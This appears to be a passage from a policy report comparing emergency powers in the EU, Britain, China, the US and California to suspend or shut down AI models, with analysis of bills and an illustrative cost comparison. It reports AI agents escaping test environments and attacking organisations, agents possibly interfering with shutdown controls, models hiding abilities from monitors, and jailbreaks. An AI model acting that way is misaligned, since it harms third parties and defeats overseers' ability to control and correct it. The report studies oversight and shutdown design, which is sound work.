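| Fine | 101 | The developer pays up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None, but the developer can respond first |

The scientific panel has up to 60 members, who advise the AI Office part-time and do not run a laboratory. Its alert must give facts and reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), but the Commission can refuse the request. The Commission can act without an alert, so a researcher with evidence of a jailbreak could go straight to the AI Office.

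When it evaluates a model, the Commission can demand API access and even the source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. CAISI and AISI have no such powers.

Under *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". Under this wording, officials could go straight to the most drastic measure without testing anything. However, a court would probably ask why a new filter would not have been enough, since EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

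A developer can also offer commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic made similar promises to the US government in June 2026, but only in letters.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, and the only penalty for ignoring a request is a fine. The Commission cannot use the article to make a cloud company or an internet provider cut off the model. Large developers with European customers would probably comply anyway, but a small foreign company with no business in Europe might not, as Italy found with DeepSeek.

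### How long a forced restriction would take

The rules on general-purpose models contain no emergency procedure, but an older law provides something close to one. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product checks. Article 18 normally requires officials to give a company at least 10 working days to respond before taking a measure. If the matter is too urgent for that, they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

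If the Commission skipped the evaluation but heard the developer, a restriction would therefore take about three weeks, including a few days each to draft the request and consider the reply. If it relied on the urgency exception, it might take only days. An ordinary case with an information request, an evaluation and a dialogue would take months. Nobody has tested any of these routes, and a developer could dispute whether an exception written for unsafe products covers an AI model.

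Staffing may slow the process as much as the law does. The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that included lawyers, economists and people who promote AI investment. Few of the office's staff can attack a model's safeguards. The office relies partly on contractors, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for help in evaluating risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. AISI spends several times that every year. Contractors can help in an emergency only if they have already signed their contracts and built their tests.

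### Quicker powers over products and platforms

The AI Act treats a model differently from an AI system, which is a product built with a model. If a system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 allows national market surveillance authorities, which check product safety, to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban the system in its own country, and the other member states and the Commission have three months to object.

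Article 75 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems that developers build on their own models, such as ChatGPT. This could be a better emergency route than Article 93, because product law was written to deal with dangerous goods and requires authorities to act rapidly on serious risks. But these powers apply to the product rather than the model, so another company's service built on the same model could stay online.

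The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has an explicit emergency clause, Article 70, which lets the Commission order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The Commission must already have opened a case and made a preliminary finding that the company broke the law. The order lasts for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew.

A case against TikTok shows how quickly this can work. On 22 April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that paid users for watching videos, because it feared the scheme was addictive. It gave the company two days to respond. TikTok suspended the scheme itself on 24 April, so the Commission did not have to issue the order.

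Article 70 covers only platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). X is one of them, so the Commission could have used Article 70 against the Grok images in January 2026, and warned the company that it might. Article 70 does not cover a hosted model that businesses reach through an API, because such a model is neither a platform nor a search engine. It also protects a service's users, so it would be hard to apply to a model that helps someone attack a hospital.

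### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first known use of its new powers concerned two incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the other, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report the inquiries, on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent information requests because it was not satisfied with the documents the companies had volunteered. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

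Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said officials were still assessing the companies' replies. By then 18 weeks had passed since the enforcement powers came into force, and the Commission was still at the second of the five steps. This suggests how long the ordinary route takes, but it is not a fair measure of the Commission's speed in an emergency, since both incidents were over.

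*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. An agent breaking out of a laboratory does not fit that definition well.

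The Commission could reasonably answer that the duty to manage risks begins before release. The act requires developers of the riskiest models to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report also mentions the view that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The timing helps the Commission's case on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had begun releasing to selected partners before the attack peaked. If any of those partners were in Europe, the exclusion may no longer have applied to that model, although it could still cover OpenAI's other model, an unreleased prototype.

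Even if the Commission won this argument, it would gain little power to stop such an attack. It can restrict how a company makes a model available on the EU market, but the prototype was not on the market. It could fine OpenAI afterwards or demand better containment, but only if OpenAI's duties cover models that are never released.

### What British ministers and Ofcom can order

AISI still depends on developers' consent. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, points out that this arrangement does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

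Ministers do have older emergency powers that might apply:

- Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have Ofcom, the communications regulator, suspend or restrict a network or communications service, to protect public safety or national security. A chatbot is not a communications service, so officials would have to act against the network that carries it.
- The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom ask a court to make app stores, payment companies or internet providers cut off a service. Courts can grant interim orders. But the act concerns illegal content and harm to children, and would be a poor fit for a model that writes attack code.
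- Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary laws in a grave emergency, such as one that threatens lives or the supply of food, water or energy. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. No government has ever used this part of the act.

The third power is broad enough to let a minister order a data centre shut down or an AI service blocked. The minister would have to show that the need was urgent and that ordinary law might not be enough. This would be easy if hospital computers had already stopped working, but very hard if a researcher had only just reported a jailbreak. None of the three laws requires ministers to consult AISI, though they presumably would.

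### The British amendment on data-centre shutdown

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in early December 2026, would update the security rules for essential services. It would extend these rules to large data centres, and the government proposed Ofcom as their regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours.

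In June, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power, with the support of 11 other MPs from several parties. He had worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, as the group describes in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The text, in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

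1. Somebody or something has compromised an important computer network.
2. An AI system caused this or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would need to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. They could restart only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. These practical duties are the amendment's best feature because they would prepare operators to obey an order quickly.

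Other parts of the text are weaker. It does not require the minister to consult AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre, so one politician could order a shutdown on anyone's advice. It sets no limit on how long a shutdown can last. Companies have a right to apply to the High Court over enforcement powers, such as closing premises, but that right does not cover the shutdown direction itself. The test also excludes a model that helps someone design a biological weapon, because no network has been compromised.

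Two members of the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, proposed a revised version in August. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the revised version extended the power to any AI system deployed on a substantial scale in Britain, which would include models that run on servers abroad. It also added prison sentences of up to two years for companies' failure to prepare. In a separate amendment, Kidron proposed that certain AI services should need AISI's approval before being offered in Britain, which would have made the institute a regulator.

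The British government rejected the shutdown power on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026). It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use it elsewhere, according to a summary of a BBC report in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026).

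That is a good argument about foreign attackers, who would use the model from another country. It is much weaker when a chatbot is harming its British users, because a block would protect most of them. It also does not apply to a rogue agent running in a British data centre, the case Sobel's amendment was mainly written for.

Ministers had not ruled out every restriction. A week earlier they were exploring powers to limit access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). On 12 October the government announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warns in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that these incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually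 plan for.

A week later, the government proposed its own clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI incidents happen and stop them recurring. Detailed rules would follow after consultation. An opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), gives a more alarming account. It says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make them run tests and punish them if they refuse. A foreign developer could fall under the rules simply because a British energy company relied on its model.

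If Smith is right about its scope, the clause would end AISI's dependence on companies' consent, its greatest weakness, but it would not create a power to halt a model overnight. The bill was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### China's power to suspend a service

China regulates chatbots mainly through the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. If a service breaks the rules, officials can order the company to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. They do not need a court's permission, and a suspension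 normally continues while the company appeals.

Local offices use this power too. In 2024, one in Chongqing made an AI writing website suspend its writing function for 15 days because it had produced illegal content. In 2025 the CAC reported that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, AI agents and other products. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked.

The CAC gets technical help from several bodies. A national standards committee, TC260, wrote the tests for chatbots, which require companies to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Many of these risks concern forbidden political content, discrimination and privacy, and a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The CAC can turn to the national computer emergency team, which it oversees, for help with cyberattacks. Universities and research institutes study more extreme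 dangers and advise the government, but they have no power to issue orders.

China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. The standards committee issued guidance that year on responding to incidents at generative AI services. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report major cyber incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure.

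These rules have gaps similar to those in Europe and America. The 2023 measures do not cover models that developers have not offered to the public, so they would not have applied to a test like OpenAI's in July. The CAC also cannot recall the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. The broad ban on illegal content lets officials suspend a chatbot for political reasons, so the system is a poor example for a democracy to follow, even if it is fast.

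### Where each government puts power and expertise

| | Who can order a halt | Who can test the model | Can the testers demand access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commission, backed by fines | AI Office and its contractors | Yes |
| Britain | Ministers, under laws written for other emergencies | AISI | No |
| China | CAC and its local offices | CAC, with standards and cyber specialists | Yes |
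| United States | Several departments, under laws written for other purposes | CAISI and the NSA | No |

The European Union has the best legal arrangement on paper, because the AI Office can compel access to a model, test it and then advise the Commission to act. However, the office has too few testers and too little practice. Britain's AISI could probably judge a jailbreak faster than the AI Office, but a minister who accepted its findings might lack the legal power to order a suitable response. China's regulator has both legal power and technical knowledge, although its expertise is mostly in content. Combining the two in one organisation also makes it less likely that anyone independent will notice a mistake.

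### Orders that cross borders

The United States has far more power over other countries' access to AI models than they have over its access. The June 2026 order made two models unavailable worldwide, whereas British or European authorities can usually cut off a model only in their own territory. The Commons committee noted that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

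American export control law did not require the Commerce Department to consult allied governments before it acted, and those governments had no formal way to object. A British hospital that lost the model could not appeal to a British authority, because no British authority had made the decision. If the models were dangerous because attackers could use them to find weaknesses, European hospitals needed to find and repair those weaknesses as much as American hospitals did. But when the department first eased the order, it restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

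A government can justify skipping a long consultation with its allies, but it should still warn them. An ally might leak the flaw or argue for days while attackers used it, and the department with power over the developer has to make the final decision anyway. American officials spent several hours on the phone with Anthropic on 12 June and could have warned allied cyber agencies in that time.

British ministers fear losing access in another way. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from new models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 7 December). Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain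 had no AI law when companies delayed or withheld those releases, so rules on AI cannot be the whole explanation. The events of June also showed that a country can lose access without passing any law of its own.

The committee wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global convention on AI safety. That would take years to negotiate. In the meantime, a government that relies on foreign models can reduce the damage from a sudden order by ensuring hospitals and other essential services can switch to a second model, or work for a few weeks without one.

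## Ways to join the power to act with the ability to judge

A government with clear legal power and good testers still has to decide whether to suspend a model before the testers have finished. Waiting may leave a dangerous model online, while acting immediately may cut people off from a harmless one. In 2026, members of Congress proposed several laws that would specify who makes this decision, what they must show and how long a suspension can last.

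### An illustrative comparison

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone reports a flaw in a model, and officials put the probability that the model is dangerous at p. A dangerous model does 10 units of harm each day it stays online, while suspending a harmless one does its users 1 unit of harm per day. A reliable expert test takes five days. The example counts no harm from suspending a dangerous model, because officials would want to suspend it anyway.

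With p = 10%, officials could follow one of these rules:

- Suspend the model for 18 days without a test, which is how long the June 2026 order lasted. The model is harmless nine times out of ten, so the average cost is 0.9 × 18 × 1 = 16.2 units.
- Test first and leave the model online in the meantime. The model is dangerous one time in ten, so the average cost is 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 5.0 units.
- Suspend the model at once, with an order that expires after five days unless the test confirms the danger. The average cost is 0.9 × 5 × 1 = 4.5 units.

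For a test that takes T days, the loss is (1 − p) × T from suspending first and 10 × p × T from testing first. Suspending first therefore leads to a smaller loss when 1 − p is less than 10p, or when p is more than 1/11 (about 9%). A faster test reduces the loss under both rules, but it doesn't change which rule is better because T cancels out.

| Rule | p = 10%, 5-day test | p = 10%, 2-day test | p = 2%, 5-day test |
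|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend for 18 days without a test | 16.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Test first | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Suspend at once, with expiry unless the test confirms the danger | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

If the probability of danger is only 2%, testing first is much better. Even ignoring the report for 18 days would cause a loss of 3.6 units, less than suspending the model during the test would. Officials therefore need someone who can tell a 10% risk from a 2% risk on the first evening, before any full test.

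A milder measure can beat both of the better rules. Suppose the developer can immediately install a crude filter that blocks 80% of the harm but causes the users of a harmless model a loss of 0.2 units a day. Using the filter during a five-day test would lead to an expected loss of 1.9 units at p = 10%. At p = 2% the expected loss would be about 1.2 units, slightly more than from leaving the model alone.

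The example leaves out several things that matter in practice. Tests can be wrong. If testers miss one dangerous model in five and nobody notices for another 30 days, the misses add an average of 6 units of harm under either testing rule at p = 10%, far more than the difference between the two rules. Some harm also cannot be undone, such as the exposure of stolen medical records. If a dangerous model did 100 units of harm a day instead of 10, suspending first would be better whenever p was above about 1%.

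Officials may also have political motives. An official who dislikes a company need only claim a 10% chance of danger to justify emergency action, and that claim is hard to disprove in an evening. An automatic expiry date on that action limits what such an official can do, but only if the testers are independent enough to disagree with the official.

### Plans and bills before 2026

Early proposals were mostly about planning. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote their 2023 framework for developers, who would correct their own models without waiting for an order. In 2024 CISA ran exercises with AI companies, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems. RAND's 2025 study of loss of control found no agreed threshold for an emergency response.

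The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would have put the Energy Department in charge of both testing and approval. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the department would have run a secure testing programme, and companies could not have sold an advanced system until it met the safety criteria. The department oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has experience with secret and dangerous technology. But the bill focused on approval before release, and Congress did not pass it.

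Governments have adopted incident reporting more readily than emergency powers. California, New York and Illinois have all adopted incident reporting. In July 2026, a House bill introduced the idea of graduated corrections to Congress, using O'Brien and colleagues' term "deployment corrections" in the title of its main section.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced that bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on 23 July. In June, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The sponsors wanted to give the government a clear power and procedure instead.

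The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of CISA, could issue an emergency order after deciding that one of these had happened:

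- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

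Incidents during structured testing do not count. The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates agencies including the NSA. These consultations could bring in the government's best testers. But the bill does not require anyone to test the model, so the secretary could consult both officials without learning anything new about it.

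An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks that it has. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the maximum daily fine is 4% of its yearly revenue from the system.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order has no expiry date and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it, so this matches the option in the worked comparison of suspending first without promising a test.

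The sponsors said the bill would address both the June order and the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits neither case well. Nobody had shown that the bypass of Fable 5 caused deaths or damage, and the model had not hidden anything. The government would have had to argue that a model tricked into finding vulnerabilities was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. In the Hugging Face case, the agents clearly escaped OpenAI's control, but OpenAI could have cited the exclusion for testing. The government could have replied that the test stopped being structured once the agents left their test environment. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may be why it fits poorly.

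### The July version of the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines this as a present or impending catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the harm by helping with a weapon,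 acting with almost no human oversight, or evading control.

The secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary decision. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To extend the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order that states the facts and reasons in writing. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

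Every order must list the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would be enough. If the developer meets the conditions, the secretary must lift the order. If the government had been required to list its conditions in June, Anthropic would not have had to discover them through negotiation. An order can also target particular users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a certain safeguard is missing.

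The table compares the emergency procedures in the two July bills.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| What they must find | A listed incident has happened | The model presents a present or impending catastrophic risk |
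| Technical test | None required | Technical assessment required for a final order, if Commerce has published a relevant method |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Appeal to the department | Petition within 48 hours, which fails if nobody answers within 5 days | Hearing on request, with a decision within 30 days |
| Appeal to a court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order |
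| Highest fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, with prison for wilful violations |

FRONTIER's procedure is closer to the rule that did best in the worked comparison at p = 10%, because the order expires on its own, but it can last up to 45 days, much longer than a five-day test. A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day could wait 30 days for the decision, and the order could continue for seven more days. The developer can also apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. On the illustrative figures, suspending a harmless model for those 14 days would cause a loss of 14 units, compared with 5 for a five-day test. The June order would have ended well before the 45-day limit, so the written conditions would have helped Anthropic more than the expiry date.

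The developer's hearing has some real safeguards. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. So a developer with a good technical defence would have to present it to the department that had just suspended its model.

### Where FRONTIER's experts fit in

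If Commerce has published a method for measuring the danger in question, it must apply that method before making the finding for a final order. If it has not, no technical assessment is required. This gives a department that wants more discretion a reason not to publish methods. Congress could remove that incentive by setting a deadline for publishing the first ones.

The secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need the under secretary's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary also appoints the under secretary, who might therefore hesitate to contradict the secretary. By contrast, the FCC cannot add equipment to its Covered List without a finding from a security body outside the commission.

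The July bill relies on private testers for much of its evidence. Commerce would license "independent verification organisations" to examine the largest developers, and a tester that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Commerce could also demand an extra assessment at any time. Because these testers would already know the model when an emergency began, a fast test would be more realistic.

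But the testing rules cover fewer companies than the emergency power. A developer needs one of these testers only if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The secretary can suspend the model of any developer that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train one, whatever its revenue. A start-up could therefore receive an emergency order about a model that no licensed tester had examined.

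The bill also addresses whether a model is dangerous if its competitors can do the same thing. It excludes information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not use the exclusion by showing that a rival chatbot gives the same answer. This closes the gap in Anthropic's jailbreak scale, under which several equally unsafe models could each score zero. But another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's public chatbot makes it available. Congress should settle this point because it was central to the dispute over Fable 5.

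### Three proposals in December

As of 4 December 2026, three proposals from members of Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan had revised one of them, FRONTIER, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December (Targeted News Service). In the House, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

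| Proposal | Who tests the models | Rule before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval |
| SAFE AI, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards |

MONITOR is the closest to California's permits for driverless cars. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach of informal permission. A formal licence could at least come with published conditions. But the regulator might hesitate to suspend a model it had approved a few weeks earlier, just as the FAA hesitated to ground the 737 MAX.

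The SAFE AI Act would do the most to combine technical knowledge with legal power. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so they might have seen the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. They would also have measurements ready when someone reported a jailbreak, which could cut the time needed to test it from days to hours. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the legislation would provide emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with due process for developers.

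Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the embedded evaluators are among those measures, the secretary would have the power to issue these orders for about a year and a half without the evaluators' expertise. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the secretary to use CAISI's existing testers until the evaluators arrive.

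Supporters of private testers can argue that the government would struggle to hire enough experts and that several competing organisations would develop better methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for government testing instead, in its comments on a blueprint that also relies on private assessors. It argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

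Government testers seem preferable for emergencies because they can use classified intelligence and do not depend on the industry for business, but CAISI would need a far larger budget. Meanwhile, the administration is moving towards outside auditors, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire them by 31 December.

None of these proposals is law. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the Senate had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

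### California's plan

California's plan of 18 November 2026 would let officials suspend a model before a court reviews the decision, whereas the FTC needs a judge's order first. Suspending first would avoid waiting days for lawyers to prepare a case, and the later review would give the developer an independent hearing. The review protects the developer more if the judge rules quickly, because a company whose customers leave in the first week gains little from a review that takes three months.

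On 7 December California state senators introduced a package of bills that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, temporarily ban self-improving AI and create safety standards, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Shutdown plans would be useful no matter who gets the power to order a shutdown, because a developer with a plan can carry out the order faster.

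A California emergency power would have the same weakness as most federal ones, because the state would probably have to ask CAISI or outside experts whether a jailbreak works. California could also refuse to let a model return after the Commerce Department had allowed it, and the developer would then have to block Californians or keep the model offline for everyone. Supporters can answer that a second authority is useful when the first is too slow or too close to a company.

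The federal proposals leave room for such state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for AI developers, but its list did not include emergency suspensions. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

### Triggers that are too vague or too narrow

Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have not settled when a shutdown would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act illustrates the problem, since three of its four triggers do not require any harm. A shopping agent that misunderstands its task and buys the wrong product has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The secretary would have to act proportionately, so a court would probably not uphold a shutdown over one bad purchase. But the company would have to obey the order before the court ruled on it.

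FRONTIER has the opposite weakness. On the first evening, an expert may be able to say that a jailbreak produces working attack code, but not whether an attack would injure 30 people or 60. Its single-incident requirement also excludes a chatbot that encourages many teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations. The Kill Switch Act could count any resulting deaths together, but officials would have to wait for the tenth death if no other trigger applied.

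A vague trigger, like the one the California DMV used against Cruise, can cover dangers nobody predicted. Lawmakers could let officials act on a vague standard for a few days and require a precise finding for anything longer. FRONTIER's provisional and final orders come close to this, but both use the same high threshold, and the provisional period is long.

### An off switch that attackers could use

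Another objection is that a kill switch would be a target. If a government had a switch that disabled a widely used model, a hostile state could try to trigger it and cut off hospitals and banks when they most needed the model. A criminal could threaten to do the same for ransom.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not require a direct connection between a government office and the developer's servers, which would make this a serious flaw. The secretary would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out with controls that most developers of hosted models already have. Anthropic took two models offline in June without special government equipment. An attacker who broke into a developer's systems could already shut down its models, so the law would add little to that danger.

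Another risk is that someone could forge an emergency order. An employee who receives an urgent message at night, threatening penalties of $20 million a day, may obey before checking who sent it. Companies and agencies could prevent this by exchanging contact details in advance, as pipeline operators already do under the TSA's directives, and by confirming every order through a second channel.

An AI agent could also interfere with the controls, as OpenAI's agents might have done in July once they had administrator access inside the company. A shutdown tool that runs in the same systems as the agents might fail in an emergency, so developers should keep it where their agents cannot reach it.

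### Political misuse

Officials could use a power to halt models to punish companies. In August, Judge Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Under either July bill, a politically appointed secretary would make the decision and could reject the experts' advice.

The sponsors' best reply is that officials already restrict models under laws with fewer safeguards. The June letter was private, had no end date and gave no reason for singling out Anthropic. FRONTIER would require written reasons, publication of final orders and notice to Congress within three days. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. If officials used another law for that purpose, the developer could ask a court to block them.

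That clause has a loophole because it depends on the official's reason for acting. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the June order on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and he could argue that this is an export control matter, not a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a new power without restricting the existing ones, which officials could still misuse.

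Congress could also require the experts' agreement before an order takes effect. This would make a purely political order harder to issue, but it might cause delays like the FAA's in 2019. A compromise would let the secretary act alone for a few days and require the testing body's written agreement to continue. This is the rule with automatic expiry in the worked comparison, and it limits the harm from a bad order to the time the test takes. The compromise would work only if the secretary could not dismiss the testers for giving an unwelcome answer.

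Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to keep a shutdown capability. This does not settle who should hold the power to use it, because someone can want every powerful model to have an off switch without wanting a cabinet secretary to control it.

### Carrying out the order

The AI Kill Switch Act handles the practical side of a shutdown, which Colgan and colleagues found neglected, better than FRONTIER does. It would require companies to have the shutdown capability before any emergency and would let officials inspect a company after an order. The department would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would help a hospital more than a warning that its software is about to stop.

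However, the department only has to consider requiring those options, and its standards for shutting down a model would be voluntary. The bill does not require exercises, unlike the British amendment on data centres. A violation caused by a technical defect also does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of finding it. This grace period is reasonable for a reporting form but not for an off switch, because a company might discover during an emergency that its switch does not work and still have 30 days to fix it.

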